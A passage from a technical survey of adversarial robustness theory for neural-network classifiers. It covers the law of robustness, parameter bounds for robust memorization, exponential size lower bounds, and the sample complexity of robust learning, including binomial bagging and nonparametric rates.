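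Peter's theorem covers every log-concave distribution (one whose density has a concave logarithm) whose variance is at most of order 1/d in every direction. Older results on these distributions give a bound on the Lipschitz constant that is weaker by a factor of √(log d). The proof of the Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture that Bizeul and co-authors announced in October 2026 removes that factor.

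### Classifiers that output labels

A classifier's output jumps from one label to another, so its Lipschitz constant is infinite and the law is trivially true. Measuring the Lipschitz constant of the scores behind the labels does not solve the problem, because dividing every score by 100 also divides the constant by 100 without changing any decision. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg et al., March 2026) therefore replaces the Lipschitz constant with *class stability*, the average distance from an input to the nearest input that gets a different label. Class stability is also more relevant to attacks than the Lipschitz constant, which measures the slope at a function's steepest point.

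Their theorem concerns a class of N classifiers with log N ≥ n, where even the best classifier has an error rate R* of at least ε on new data. Under isoperimetry and some regularity conditions, with high probability, any classifier in the class whose training error rate is at most R* − ε has a class stability of at most order

(1/ε) · √(log N / (nd)),

or of order √(log(1/ε)/d) if that is larger. Here log N plays the role of the number of parameters. For inputs of length 1 and a fixed ε, one parameter per example allows an average distance of about 1/√d, which is 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions. An average distance of order 1 takes about nd parameters, as in the original law.

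The reason is that distance to the boundary, counted as positive on one side and negative on the other, has Lipschitz constant 1. Under isoperimetry, this signed distance is within about 1/√d of its mean for most inputs. If the average distance is much larger than that, the sign almost never changes, and the classifier gives nearly every input the same label. Such a classifier is unlikely to match noisy labels by chance. A weakness of this measure is that a classifier that ignores its input counts as perfectly stable.

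Networks with continuous parameters need a stricter measure of robustness, because a tiny change in a parameter can reverse every label. For example, moving w from 0.001 to −0.001 flips the sign of w · tanh(x) for every nonzero x. For these networks, von Berg and colleagues divided the average size of the score by the score's Lipschitz constant. This ratio is never larger than the average distance to the boundary. Robustness by this measure again requires about nd parameters.

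They also trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until each labelled at least 99% of its training images correctly. Some were convolutional, and others were fully connected with four or eight hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 neurons. They attacked the test images with changes of Euclidean length up to 2 and recorded the length of the smallest change that succeeded. On CIFAR-10, the average length grew with width and then levelled off. On MNIST, it grew with width for four-layer networks, but for eight-layer networks it fell at first as width increased. The narrow eight-layer networks had needed up to seven passes through the data to reach 99%, while the widest had needed only two. When all the eight-layer networks trained for seven passes, the average length grew with width.

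These results agree with the direction of the law but hardly test its scaling. The fully connected networks labelled only about half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The widest had about 36 million parameters, roughly a quarter of nd if d is the number of pixel values, so the levelling-off came before the law would predict it. Von Berg and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to the task, because even the best possible classifier has a boundary at some finite distance. Part of the measured increase could also come from attacks working less well on wide networks, since an attack shows only that the boundary is no farther away than the altered image it found.

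In a further experiment with artificial Gaussian data, stability grew with network width when the variance was small. At larger variances, which weaken the concentration that isoperimetry describes, stability fell for the widest networks.

### Enough parameters do not guarantee robustness

The law gives only the smallest Lipschitz constant that a model of a given size could have, so a fall in stability does not contradict it. Training may not find a function whose constant is close to that minimum, and some architectures may not be able to represent one.

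Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) found that about nd parameters are enough for the robustness that the law allows in one simplified model of neural networks, but not in another. In a random features model, the first layer has fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. According to Peter's summary, these models remain non-robust at every level of overparameterization, by the paper's measure of sensitivity. A neural tangent kernel model instead approximates how a network's output responds to small changes in its weights. When the neurons' activation function is even, meaning that ψ(−t) = ψ(t), these models reach the robustness that the law allows once p is about nd.

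Shmalo's experiments also showed a gap between trained networks and the bound. The data were 192 random points in 24 dimensions with coin-flip labels, and training penalized steepness. Between 24 and 384 neurons, √(n/k) falls from 2.83 to 0.71, but the estimated Lipschitz constant fell only from 5.52 to 4.75. Training may have missed smoother networks of these sizes, because the penalty acted on a rough upper bound for the Lipschitz constant and training stopped short of the optimum.

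The raw number of parameters can also be the wrong count to use. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024) extended the law to sparse networks, in which pruning has set many weights to zero. Their effective parameter count includes the information about the training data contained in the choice of which weights to keep.

### Smoothness on training data and error on new data

Even a model that attains the smallest possible Lipschitz constant may do badly on new inputs. More and colleagues (February 2026) studied how the two are related. Let E be a model's mean squared error on the unaltered training data, and suppose that the attacker may move each input by a distance of up to ρ. This changes each output by at most Lρ, so the training error under attack is at most

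(√E + Lρ)².

The expected squared error of any function on new data is at least the noise level σ², with or without an attacker. In the earlier example, where annotators flip 5% of the labels, σ² is 0.19. With E = 0.09, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, a model's training error under attack is at most (0.3 + 0.1)² = 0.16, but its error on new data is at least 0.19. Making the model smoother while it fits equally well lowers the first bound but not the second, so the guaranteed gap widens.

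The error on new data can also be far above 0.19. Bubeck and Sellke's sum of bumps is zero on nearly every new input, so its error there is about 1 when the labels are ±1.

More and colleagues derived lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant from the gap between training and test error. For all bounded smooth functions together, they recovered the n^(1/d) bound of Wu and colleagues, whatever the value of ρ. The bound did depend on ρ when they considered only functions with a small robust loss on new data. As n grows, this second bound approaches (σ − √(σ² − ε))/ρ, the Lipschitz constant at which the guaranteed gap closes. In the example above, this is about 1.4.

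More and colleagues emphasize that the order of the bound changes in the restricted case. The restricted functions belong to the larger class, so the n^(1/d) bound still applies to them, and the change does not make the requirement stricter. Neither bound contains the number of parameters, so neither sets a minimum size for a network with low robust error on new data.

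## How large a network must be to be robust on training data and on new data

The law of robustness bounds a network's steepest slope, but a network can be steep somewhere without being vulnerable. Other theorems bound the number of parameters a network needs so that no allowed change to an input alters the label the network gives it. A moderate number is always enough for a finite training set. The number needed for new inputs from the same distribution grows exponentially with the input dimension for at least some distributions.

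### Memorizing points without robustness

A deep ReLU network can reproduce arbitrary labels on N points in d dimensions with only about √N parameters, up to logarithmic factors, far fewer than the rule of thumb of one parameter per point. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, describe one such network. The first layer projects the points onto a line on which they stay distinct. The points then fall into about √N blocks of about √N neighbours each, and two very large numbers per block encode the positions and labels of its points as strings of bits. Given an input, the later layers select the numbers for its block, unpack them bit by bit, and output the label stored for the matching position.

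Each of these numbers holds roughly √N bits, so it can be exponentially large in √N. The law of robustness assumes parameters of at most polynomial size, so it doesn't apply to such networks. Yang and Yang recall that the saving also disappears if the smallest distance between points may be exponentially small in N, in which case the network again needs on the order of N parameters.

### Memorizing a ball around each point

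Robust memorization means classifying every training point and a ball around it correctly. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, express its difficulty through the robustness ratio

ρ = (radius of the protected balls) / (half the smallest distance between training points with different labels).

At ρ = 0 the problem is ordinary memorization. At ρ = 1 balls from different classes touch, and no continuous function can label both balls correctly. Only the ratio ρ matters, because rescaling the data multiplies both distances by the same factor.

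Using Euclidean distance and ignoring constants and logarithms, they proved that the following numbers of parameters are enough for every data set, plus d for the connections to the input:

- √N, if ρ is at most 1/(5N√d);
- N · d^(1/4) · ρ^(1/2), if ρ is between that value and 1/(5√d);
- N · d² · ρ⁴, if ρ is larger.

They also proved that a size that works for every data set must be at least of order

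(ρ² · min(N, d) + 1) · d + min(1/√(1 − ρ²), √d) · √N.

When ρ is very small, both bounds are about √N + d, so robustness needs no extra parameters. The table shows the bounds for 10,000 points in 100 dimensions, again without constants and logarithms, though the width column has no hidden constant.

| ρ | Minimum width of first layer | Lower bound on parameters | Sufficient parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
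| 0.000001 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 200 | 1,100 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 300 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 2,700 | 6 million |
| 0.9 | 81 | 8,400 | 66 million |

At ρ = 0.5 the two bounds differ by a factor of more than 2,000, so the number of parameters needed for substantial robustness is unknown. The upper bound is larger partly because Kim and colleagues count every entry of the weight matrices, including zeros. In *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) count only nonzero weights and need about Nd of them (one million here) when ρ is below 1/2. Their network, like Bubeck and Sellke's sum of bumps, uses about d weights per training point.

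In the range covered by the second row of the table, the network may mislabel a small fraction of each ball. This fraction can be made arbitrarily small, but an attacker who searches the ball could still find the mislabelled part, so the network isn't robust in the strict sense. Kim and colleagues can remove the error by adding neurons whose output, unlike that of ReLU neurons, is discontinuous.

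### Why protected balls require width and parameters

The width bound comes from a data set of d + 1 points. The origin has one label, and the d points one unit along each coordinate axis have the other. The smallest distance between the classes is 1, so the protected balls have radius ρ/2.

Suppose the first layer has m < d neurons. It computes m weighted sums of the input, so the input can move along a (d − m)-dimensional subspace without changing any of those sums, and therefore without changing the network's output. If such a movement could carry a point from the ball around the origin into the ball around an axis point, the network would give both points the same label. To prevent this, every axis point must be at least ρ from the subspace. But the squared distances from the d axis points to any such subspace add up to m, so at least one is no more than m/d. Therefore ρ² ≤ m/d, and the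 first layer needs at least ρ²d neurons, however deep the network is.

Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025), in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization*, studied how the whole network's width limits the protected radius. If the width k is smaller than d, the largest ratio that a network can guarantee for every data set shrinks at least as fast as N^(−2/k), up to a constant. One well-known √N-parameter memorizer has width 12, so this limit on its ratio falls tenfold when the data set grows a millionfold. The width has to grow like log N for the protected radius not to shrink with N. Logarithmic width is also enough if ρ is at most about 1/√d, where the ρ²d bound starts to exceed 1.

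The other part of the lower bound uses the VC dimension. The k points that lie one unit along the first k axes can be assigned any labels s₁, …, s_k, each +1 or −1. For each choice of labels, we place one training point at s = (s₁, …, s_k), with label +1, and another at −s, with label −1. Half the distance between them is √k. The axis points labeled +1 lie at distance √(k − 1) from s, and the rest lie at that distance from −s. If ρ is above √(1 − 1/k), the protected balls cover all k axis points and give each its chosen label.

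So a network architecture that can robustly memorize any two points can label k points in every possible way, where k is about 1/(1 − ρ²) but never more than d. If it can robustly memorize any N points, it can do the same for kN/2 points, because N/2 such pairs can be placed far apart. The VC dimension of a ReLU network with P parameters is at most about P², and only very deep networks, which run many steps in sequence, can approach that maximum. P must therefore be at least of order √(kN), which gives the second term of the bound.

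The upper bounds come from networks that project the data to m dimensions, as in Bubeck and Sellke's construction. The projection shrinks distances by a factor of about √(m/d) but leaves the radius of the balls unchanged. The balls stay apart if m is a few times ρ²d, and the network then uses about m² parameters per point, or about Nρ⁴d² in total. When ρ is tiny, projecting to about log N dimensions is enough. A grid can then be placed so that each ball lies inside a single cell, and the bit-packing memorizer has to store only one label per occupied cell.

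### New inputs can require exponential size

A network that is robust on its training data may still fail near new inputs. Li and colleagues asked how large a network must be to have low robust error on a whole distribution. They assumed that points from different classes are always at least 2ε apart and that a flat boundary separates the classes. Under these assumptions, ordinary classification is easy, and a polynomial-time algorithm can learn a linear classifier with error β from about d/β² examples. Yet for some distributions of this kind, every ReLU network with fewer than about

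(1/(2ε))^((d−1)/6)

parameters has a robust error above a fixed constant. This remains true when the attacker's radius is only a small fraction of ε.

The proof uses a grid in the first d − 1 coordinates, with K ≈ 1/(2ε) values for each, and a coin toss for every one of the K^(d−1) grid positions. Each position has one data point, labelled with the result of its toss, and the point's last coordinate is slightly above 1/2 for heads and slightly below for tails. Any two points are at least 2ε apart because they occupy different grid positions. A linear classifier can label the points correctly by checking whether the last coordinate exceeds 1/2. But an attacker can set that coordinate to exactly 1/2, and then the label can only be found by looking up the grid position in the table of coin tosses.

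Suppose that networks with M parameters could handle every possible table. One larger architecture with about M³ parameters contains all of these networks, so it could label the K^(d−1) grid positions in every possible way. If the networks may get up to 10% of the positions wrong, a counting argument shows that the larger architecture's VC dimension is still at least K^(d−1)/20. Since the VC dimension is at most about the square of the number of parameters, M⁶ must be at least of order K^(d−1). Ignoring constants, with ε = 0.05 the networks need at least 10¹⁰ parameters in 61 dimensions and 10²⁰ in 121. The same argument applies to any family of models whose VC dimension is polynomial in the number of parameters.

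On a training set of N points from this task, by contrast, about Nd parameters are enough for robustness, because the network has to store only the N table entries in that set. *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023) combines such a memorizer with an ordinary classifier. The combined network's size is polynomial whenever the ordinary classifier's is. It is accurate on unaltered new data and robust on the training data, but not robust on new data. This pattern matches the overfitting that Rice and colleagues observed in adversarial training, although the match doesn't prove that their networks worked this way.

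Making a network larger may not make it robust if it is trained without regard to attacks. Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, analysed two-layer networks that minimize the ordinary training loss. They proved that when altered copies of the training data are much harder to fit than the originals, robust accuracy has an upper limit, even for very wide networks. They cite the lookup-table task as a case where alterations within a small radius can make the data that much harder to fit.

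### How much the exponential bound says about real tasks

The exponential bound is for the worst-case distribution, in which the labels form a random table. No classifier, neural network or not, can compress such a table much. The labels of photographs are presumably far more regular, since people learn to recognize cats without memorizing every possible cat.

*Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) shows that the required size need not depend on d if the attacker's radius is small enough and the function to be learned is very smooth. This is a strong assumption, because the degree of smoothness must grow in proportion to d. The paper also proves only that good networks exist among those that minimize the adversarial training loss, not that training finds them.

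Real data may also be simpler because they lie near a manifold, a curved surface whose dimension k is much smaller than d. For data on a manifold, Li and colleagues proved an upper bound on the required network size that is exponential in roughly k instead of d, if the attacker stays on the manifold. Adding noise to a photograph's pixels generally moves the photograph off the manifold. They also proved a lower bound, of order (2ε√(d/k))^(−k/2), which still grows exponentially with k when ε is small enough.

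Neither bound is informative for MNIST. The dataset has d = 784, Li and colleagues cite a k of about 10, and the smallest distance between training images of different digits is 0.737 in the maximum norm. Without hidden constants, these values give a lower bound of less than one parameter. For attacks of size 0.1, the upper bound is about 10²⁰ parameters, even if its exponent is only 10. Yet in the capacity experiment, about 2×10⁵ parameters were enough for 90% robust accuracy against attacks of size 0.3.

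### The debate over well-separated images

That distance of 0.737 comes from *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), in which Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues challenged the view that robustness and accuracy must conflict. They used the maximum norm to measure how far apart the classes are in four image collections. The last column below shows the usual attack radius divided by half the distance between classes.

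| Data set | Usual attack radius | Smallest distance between classes | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.29 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.66 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.06 |

For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, the distances exclude a few noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. All four ratios are below 1, so protected balls from different classes do not overlap. The ratios are also far above the range where robustness is known to require no extra parameters.

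Yang and colleagues then proved that a robust classifier exists whenever points from different classes are at least 2r apart. Their classifier scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest point of that class, divided by r, and picks the class with the lowest score. A cat image scores 0 for "cat" and at least 2 for every other class. Each score has Lipschitz constant 1/r, so changing the image by less than r changes each score by less than 1, and "cat" remains the lowest. The classifier is therefore both smooth and perfectly accurate.

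The classifier is defined by an input's distance to every image that could occur in each class, and the proof puts no upper bound on the number of parameters needed to compute it. The lookup-table task also has such a classifier, and no small network approximates it. Li and colleagues showed that even when classes are at least 2ε apart, some pairs of classes require a network of exponential size just to classify unaltered inputs correctly. The measurements also cover only the images in the collections, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and the full distribution may contain closer pairs.

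To show that networks can represent such classifiers, they trained standard architectures with access to the test images. Accuracy under attack reached at least 99.9% on MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, so an ordinary-sized network can be robust on those images. However, fitting a known, finite set of images is the memorization problem, which takes only moderate size, so the experiment does not show how large a network must be to do well on unseen images.

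Li and colleagues conjectured that robust accuracy falls on new data because practical networks cannot represent the robust classifier, whereas Yang and colleagues blamed training methods. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly classified about 93% of training images under attack but only 43.5% of test images. They also tested TRADES, a training method that penalizes changes in the prediction near each image. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, raised its robust test accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%. The network stayed the same size, so size cannot explain all of the shortfall, though it could still explain much of what remained.

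The lookup-table argument alone does not show whether robustness is limited by too few parameters or too few examples. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, used nearly the same construction to show that a learner needs exponentially many examples, because it cannot infer unseen entries from those it has seen. They also found that networks with a Lipschitz constant constrained to at most 1 could fit real training images robustly but did much worse on new ones. More training data reliably improved robust accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which they took as evidence that data are the main limit.

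## Whether robust learning needs more data

Robust learning can run short of examples even when the classes are as simple as two round clouds of points, with no random lookup table behind the labels. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, for a task that takes only one example to learn without robustness. For years their result was the main theoretical evidence that robustness requires more data. In 2026, two independent proofs showed that robustness does not require more data in the worst case over all distributions.

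### Two Gaussian clouds

A coin flip sets the label y to +1 or −1, and the input is x = yθ + σg. The unknown vector θ has length √d, so its coordinates have a typical size of 1, and g has d independent standard Gaussian entries. The noise level σ is a small constant times d^(1/4), so in high dimensions the noise in each coordinate is much larger than the signal.

To learn from a single example, one can multiply the input by its label and use the result, w = yx = θ + σg, as the weights of a linear classifier. For a new input with noise g′, the score times the correct label behaves like

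d + σ(θ·g + θ·g′) + σ²(g·g′).

Each of the three inner products has a typical size of √d. The middle term is then of order d^(3/4), which is negligible next to d, and the last is a small constant times d. The signal is therefore larger than the other two terms combined, and the standard error is at most 1%. If σ grew faster than d^(1/4), the last term would become much larger than the signal.

An attacker who may shift each coordinate by ε lowers this score by ε‖w‖₁. The weights are mostly noise, with an average size of about 0.8σ, so the attack removes about 0.8εσd from a signal of d. Averaging yx over n examples shrinks the noise in each weight to σ/√n and leaves the signal unchanged. The classifier then survives the attack roughly when

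0.8 · εσ/√n < 1, or n > 0.64 · ε²σ².

Since σ² is of order √d, robustness requires on the order of ε²√d examples. Ordinary classification can be accurate even with very noisy weights, because the errors they cause mostly cancel in the sum. The attacker makes all of these errors add up in the same direction, so the learner has to average the noise away in every coordinate.

For example, when d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.25, one training example gives a standard error well below 0.1% but a robust error of about one half. When d = 100 million and σ = 50, one training example is still enough for standard accuracy, but robustness requires slightly more than 100.

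No learning algorithm can do much better, even if it outputs nonlinear classifiers. To prove this, Schmidt and colleagues draw θ from a standard Gaussian distribution. Let θ̂ be the average of θ given the n training examples. Given only those examples, a new positive input follows a Gaussian distribution centred on θ̂, and a new negative input follows the same distribution centred on −θ̂. The attacker subtracts θ̂ from positive inputs and adds it to negative ones. Both distributions are then centred on zero, so the altered input carries no information about its label and every classifier is wrong half of the time.

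The attacker is allowed to do this as long as no coordinate of θ̂ is larger than ε. These coordinates are Gaussian with standard deviation √(n/(σ² + n)), which is about √n/σ when n is small. The largest of the d coordinates is about √(2 log d) standard deviations, so the attack is allowed until n reaches about ε²σ²/(2 log d). This is of order ε²√d/log d, which matches the number of examples averaging needs except for the logarithm. The same two shifts defeat every classifier trained on those examples, so the attacker doesn't need to know which classifier is used.

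### Binary inputs and the 2018 image experiments

The gap depends on the kind of noise. The same paper's second task is a version of Nakkiran's coin-flip task. Every coordinate is +1 or −1 and agrees with yθᵢ with probability ½ + τ, where θ is an unknown string of signs. If τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4), one example is again enough for a standard error of 1%. At that level of τ, a linear classifier needs on the order of √d/log d examples to withstand changes of about τ, and no number of examples makes it robust to changes larger than 3τ. With Nakkiran's rounding step, however, one example is enough for a robust error of 1% at any ε below 1.

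MNIST images are nearly black and white, so rounding each pixel to black or white should reduce the data needed for robust learning. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced a network's first layer with a fixed thresholding layer that does this rounding, the network needed far fewer MNIST images to become robust. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values, thresholding made no significant difference.

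CIFAR-10 also had the larger shortfall. An adversarially trained network fitted the training set even under attack, but it classified only 47% of test images correctly under attack, compared with about 87% of unaltered ones. The researchers then trained networks on subsets of different sizes. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, accuracy on unaltered images levelled off with far fewer training images than accuracy under attack did. The researchers suggested that CIFAR-10 might be too small. But these experiments tested only adversarial training of standard networks, and a better method might need fewer images.

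### Examples without labels

In the Gaussian task, the additional examples do not need labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues proved this in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) for self-training, which learns a rough classifier from a few labelled examples and uses it to guess labels for the rest. Suppose the rough classifier is right two thirds of the time. Averaging each input times its guessed label then gives about θ/3 plus noise. The wrong guesses shrink the signal by a constant factor, but the noise falls as the number of inputs grows, so the weights still approach the direction of θ.

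The theorem requires 72 times as many unlabelled inputs as the corresponding theorem requires labelled ones, though neither constant is likely to be the best possible. Irrelevant inputs raise the requirement further. If only a tenth of the unlabelled inputs are relevant to the task, the procedure needs ten times as many relevant inputs as it would if all of them were relevant.

Carmon and colleagues also tested the idea on photographs. They added 500,000 unlabelled images to the 50,000 labelled ones in CIFAR-10 and reached 62.5% accuracy under attack, compared with 55.4% for the TRADES method without the extra images. Self-training on the same images without robust training gave 0% accuracy under attack. On SVHN, adding 531,000 unlabelled images improved accuracy under attack by 4 to 10 percentage points, and restoring their true labels added at most one more point.

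Two concurrent papers report similar results. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) found that, in a Gaussian task, unlabelled data can make robust learning almost as easy as ordinary learning. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that, in CIFAR-10 experiments starting from 4,000 labelled images, adding unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement from adding the same number of labelled ones.

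### How far apart the classes are

Gaussian classes overlap, so no classifier is perfect on them. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, instead studied tasks that some linear classifier solves with zero robust error. They found that the number of examples needed depends on the gap that remains between the classes after each point is expanded into a ball of the attacker's radius.

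If no room is left between the classes, only one flat boundary separates them. To find it, a learner must see points close to the edges of both classes, and the number it needs grows with the dimension d. For any learning algorithm and any number n of training examples, some task of this kind leaves a robust error of at least order d/n. The same tasks are easy to learn when robustness is not required. If the classes are far apart relative to their overall size, the classifier with the widest margin has a standard (non-robust) error of order 1/n, whatever the dimension.

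If a gap of γ remains on each side of the boundary after each data point is expanded into a ball, a simple algorithm reaches a robust error of order (D/γ)²/n, where D is the Euclidean diameter of the expanded data. The algorithm goes through the training examples once, and for each one it finds the alteration that most damages the current linear classifier. If that alteration causes an error, the algorithm adds the altered input, multiplied by its label, to the weights.

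The dimension d does not appear explicitly in this bound, but D can depend on d. Under the maximum norm, the ball of radius r is a cube whose opposite corners are 2r√d apart. Unless γ grows with √d, the bound is again of order d/n.

### Guarantees for every distribution

Learning theorists usually want a guarantee that holds for every distribution. Suppose a class of classifiers has VC dimension V and, for a given perturbation set, contains a classifier with zero robust error on the unknown distribution. In ordinary learning, any classifier in the class that fits about V training examples is good enough, up to a factor that depends on the target error. The robust counterpart of this method, robust empirical risk minimization, picks the classifier for which the fewest training examples can be misclassified after an allowed perturbation. Adversarial training is a practical approximation of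 it.

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, proved that this method can fail however many examples it receives, even when V = 1. Their proof constructs a class in which each classifier has its own weak spots. It starts with 3m points whose perturbation sets do not overlap. For every choice of m of these points, the class contains a classifier that outputs −1 at one location in the perturbation set of each chosen point and +1 everywhere else. No two classifiers output −1 at the same location. The VC dimension is therefore at most 1, because two locations where the same classifier outputs −1 always receive equal labels, and two locations where different classifiers output −1 never both receive −1.

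Now let the data be spread evenly over 2m of the points, all with label +1. One classifier in the class has its weak spots at the m points that never occur, so its robust error is zero. After m examples, a learner cannot tell which of the unseen points never occur. A proper learner must output a member of the class, so its classifier must have m weak spots. It can keep them away from the points it has seen, but on average at least half fall on points that do occur, which gives a robust error of at least a quarter. Combining such classes for every m gives a single class that no proper learner can learn robustly with any finite number of examples.

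An improper learner can return the classifier that always outputs +1, which is not in the class and has zero robust error. It can also obtain this classifier by taking a majority vote among any three different classifiers in the class, because no two of them output -1 at the same point.

Montasser and colleagues proved that some improper learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension V and every perturbation set. Their learner combines many classifiers by boosting, which trains each new classifier with more weight on the errors of the earlier ones. Their bound on the number of examples grows roughly like V · V\*, where V\* is the dual VC dimension, the largest number of classifiers in the class whose outputs can form every possible pattern as the input varies. Because V\* can be as large as 2^(V+1) − 1, the bound left open whether robust learning might need exponentially more data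 than ordinary learning.

A large or even infinite VC dimension does not always make robust learning hard. For example, if the class contains every possible classifier and the attacker may replace any input with any other, only constant classifiers can be robust. If one of them has zero robust error, a single labeled example is enough to identify it.

### Binomial bagging

Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and, shortly afterwards, Hanneke and Shaeiri removed the exponential. To reach a robust error of a with probability 1 − δ, it is enough to have on the order of

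(V + log(1/δ)) / a

examples, for every distribution on which some classifier in the class has zero robust error. Ordinary learning needs just as many in the worst case, up to a constant factor. If no classifier in the class is perfectly robust, coming within a of the best one takes on the order of (V + log(1/δ))/a² examples, which again matches ordinary learning. The theorem puts no condition on the perturbation set, which need not be a ball.

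Both proofs use bagging, which trains many classifiers on random selections of the data and combines their predictions by vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri's version, binomial bagging, keeps each of the n training examples independently with probability 1/2. In its exact form, the algorithm runs robust empirical risk minimization on each of the 2ⁿ possible subsets and labels a new input by majority vote.

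The proof tests the algorithm on each training example after running it on the others. If q is the number of examples on which an attacker can make the vote wrong, two counts show that q is at most 60V.

1. *Many subsets produce many errors.* For each of the q examples, choose one alteration that defeats the vote. Half of all subsets omit the example, and at least half of those produce classifiers that get the alteration wrong. So at least a quarter of all subsets fail on each alteration, and the average subset fails on at least q/4 of them. It follows that at least one sixteenth of all subsets fail on q/5 or more.

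2. *Few subsets can share the same errors.* A class of VC dimension V can produce at most (eq/V)^V different patterns of right and wrong answers on q alterations when q is at least V. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 2ⁿ/(16(eq/V)^V) subsets. But a subset that contains an example produces a classifier that is right on all its alterations. Every subset with this pattern must omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(n − q/5) subsets do.

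Together, the counts give 2^(q/5) ≤ 16(eq/V)^V. The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only polynomially. The inequality fails once q reaches 60V, so q must be less than 60V. Each training example is equally likely to be the one removed, so the expected robust error on new data is at most about 60V/n. With V = 10, for example, 12,000 examples guarantee an expected robust error of at most about 5%.

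Voting helps because an attacker must find one alteration that fools at least half of the classifiers at once, instead of looking for a weak spot in a single classifier.

A proper learner can sometimes use a single classifier from the class in place of the majority vote. Suppose that for every finite collection of classifiers from the class, some member of the class agrees with the collection's majority wherever fewer than one in k of the collection dissent. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that a proper learner then needs only on the order of (kV log k + log(1/δ))/a examples.

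### The price in computation

With only 100 examples, the exact algorithm would have to train about 10³⁰ classifiers. A random sample of subsets gives nearly the same vote, and the number of subsets needed is of order V\*, plus a logarithmic term. For linear classifiers V\* is about the same as V, and for networks of threshold units it is at most polynomial in V. For some classes it is exponential in V, so a class with V = 20 can have a V\* of 2,097,151.

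Montasser proved that learners that can access the class only through robust empirical risk minimization sometimes need to run it at least V\* times. For some classes, any such learner that runs it fewer times has a robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however many examples it has. This is because there are always two inputs with opposite correct labels to which each returned classifier gives the same label. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a vote among three classifiers is enough to learn from the optimal number of examples.

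Each run may be computationally intractable. The finished classifier is a vote among N classifiers, so it has about N times the parameters of a single one and needs about N times the computation per input. Montasser's lower bound covers only training, so a smaller classifier might be able to replace the vote after training, as the constant +1 classifier does in the weak-spot example. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that bagging might be viewed as a form of overparameterization, but they do not prove an equivalence.

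### Why the √d gap remains

In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers and concluded that models that are both accurate and robust need more training samples than models that are only accurate. They also noted that most of the formal results concerned simple synthetic distributions. The 2026 theorem is compatible with those results because it compares only the two worst cases.

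Linear classifiers in d dimensions have a VC dimension of d + 1, and in the worst case both standard and robust learning need on the order of d examples. The Gaussian task needs fewer, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tasks with no room between the classes need that many.

The theorem also compares the two kinds of learning for the same class, which must contain a robust classifier. In the lookup-table task no linear classifier is robust, and a class with a robust classifier for every possible table has a VC dimension exponential in d. The theorem is therefore consistent with the exponential sample requirement that Prach and Lampert found, since robustness can require a richer class, which can require more data.

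The bound is too weak to settle whether image networks are limited by a lack of data. The VC dimension of a network with millions of parameters is typically in the millions or higher, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 60V/n is far above 1. But the theory offers a second explanation for the poor robust accuracy on new images. Adversarial training outputs a single network from a fixed class, and methods of this kind can provably fail even with unlimited data. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether combining adversarially trained networks in a similar way would reduce the overfitting.

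### When more data stops helping

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, do without a fixed class. They assume only that the probability of label 1 varies smoothly with the input and is rarely close to one half. Let β measure the smoothness, with larger values for smoother functions, and let the chance that the probability lies within t of one half be at most of order t^α. The attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of r. Under some further conditions, including αβ < 1, the best learner's robust error exceeds the lowest possible standard error, in the worst case, by an amount of order

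n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + r^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

The term with n is the usual rate for ordinary classification, so the attack does not slow down learning from data. The term with r remains even if the distribution is known exactly. With d = 1, β = 1 and α = ½, the sum is n^(−1/2) + r^(3/4). For r = 0.01, the attack term is about 0.03, and the two terms are equal at n = 1,000. Ignoring constants, examples beyond the first few thousand do little to reduce the total. If the smoothness differs between directions, the attack term depends only on the least smooth direction, so extra smoothness in other directions can speed up learning but does not reduce the attack term.

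That loss comes from narrow regions where the likelier label differs from the one around them. Ignoring a region of width h loses accuracy of order h^(β+1), because the region has width h and the likelier label has an advantage of about h^β there. Giving the region its own label creates a boundary that the attacker can push nearby inputs across, which loses accuracy of order r. Ignoring the region therefore loses less when h is below about r^(1/(β+1)), which is 0.1 in the example, ten times the attack radius.

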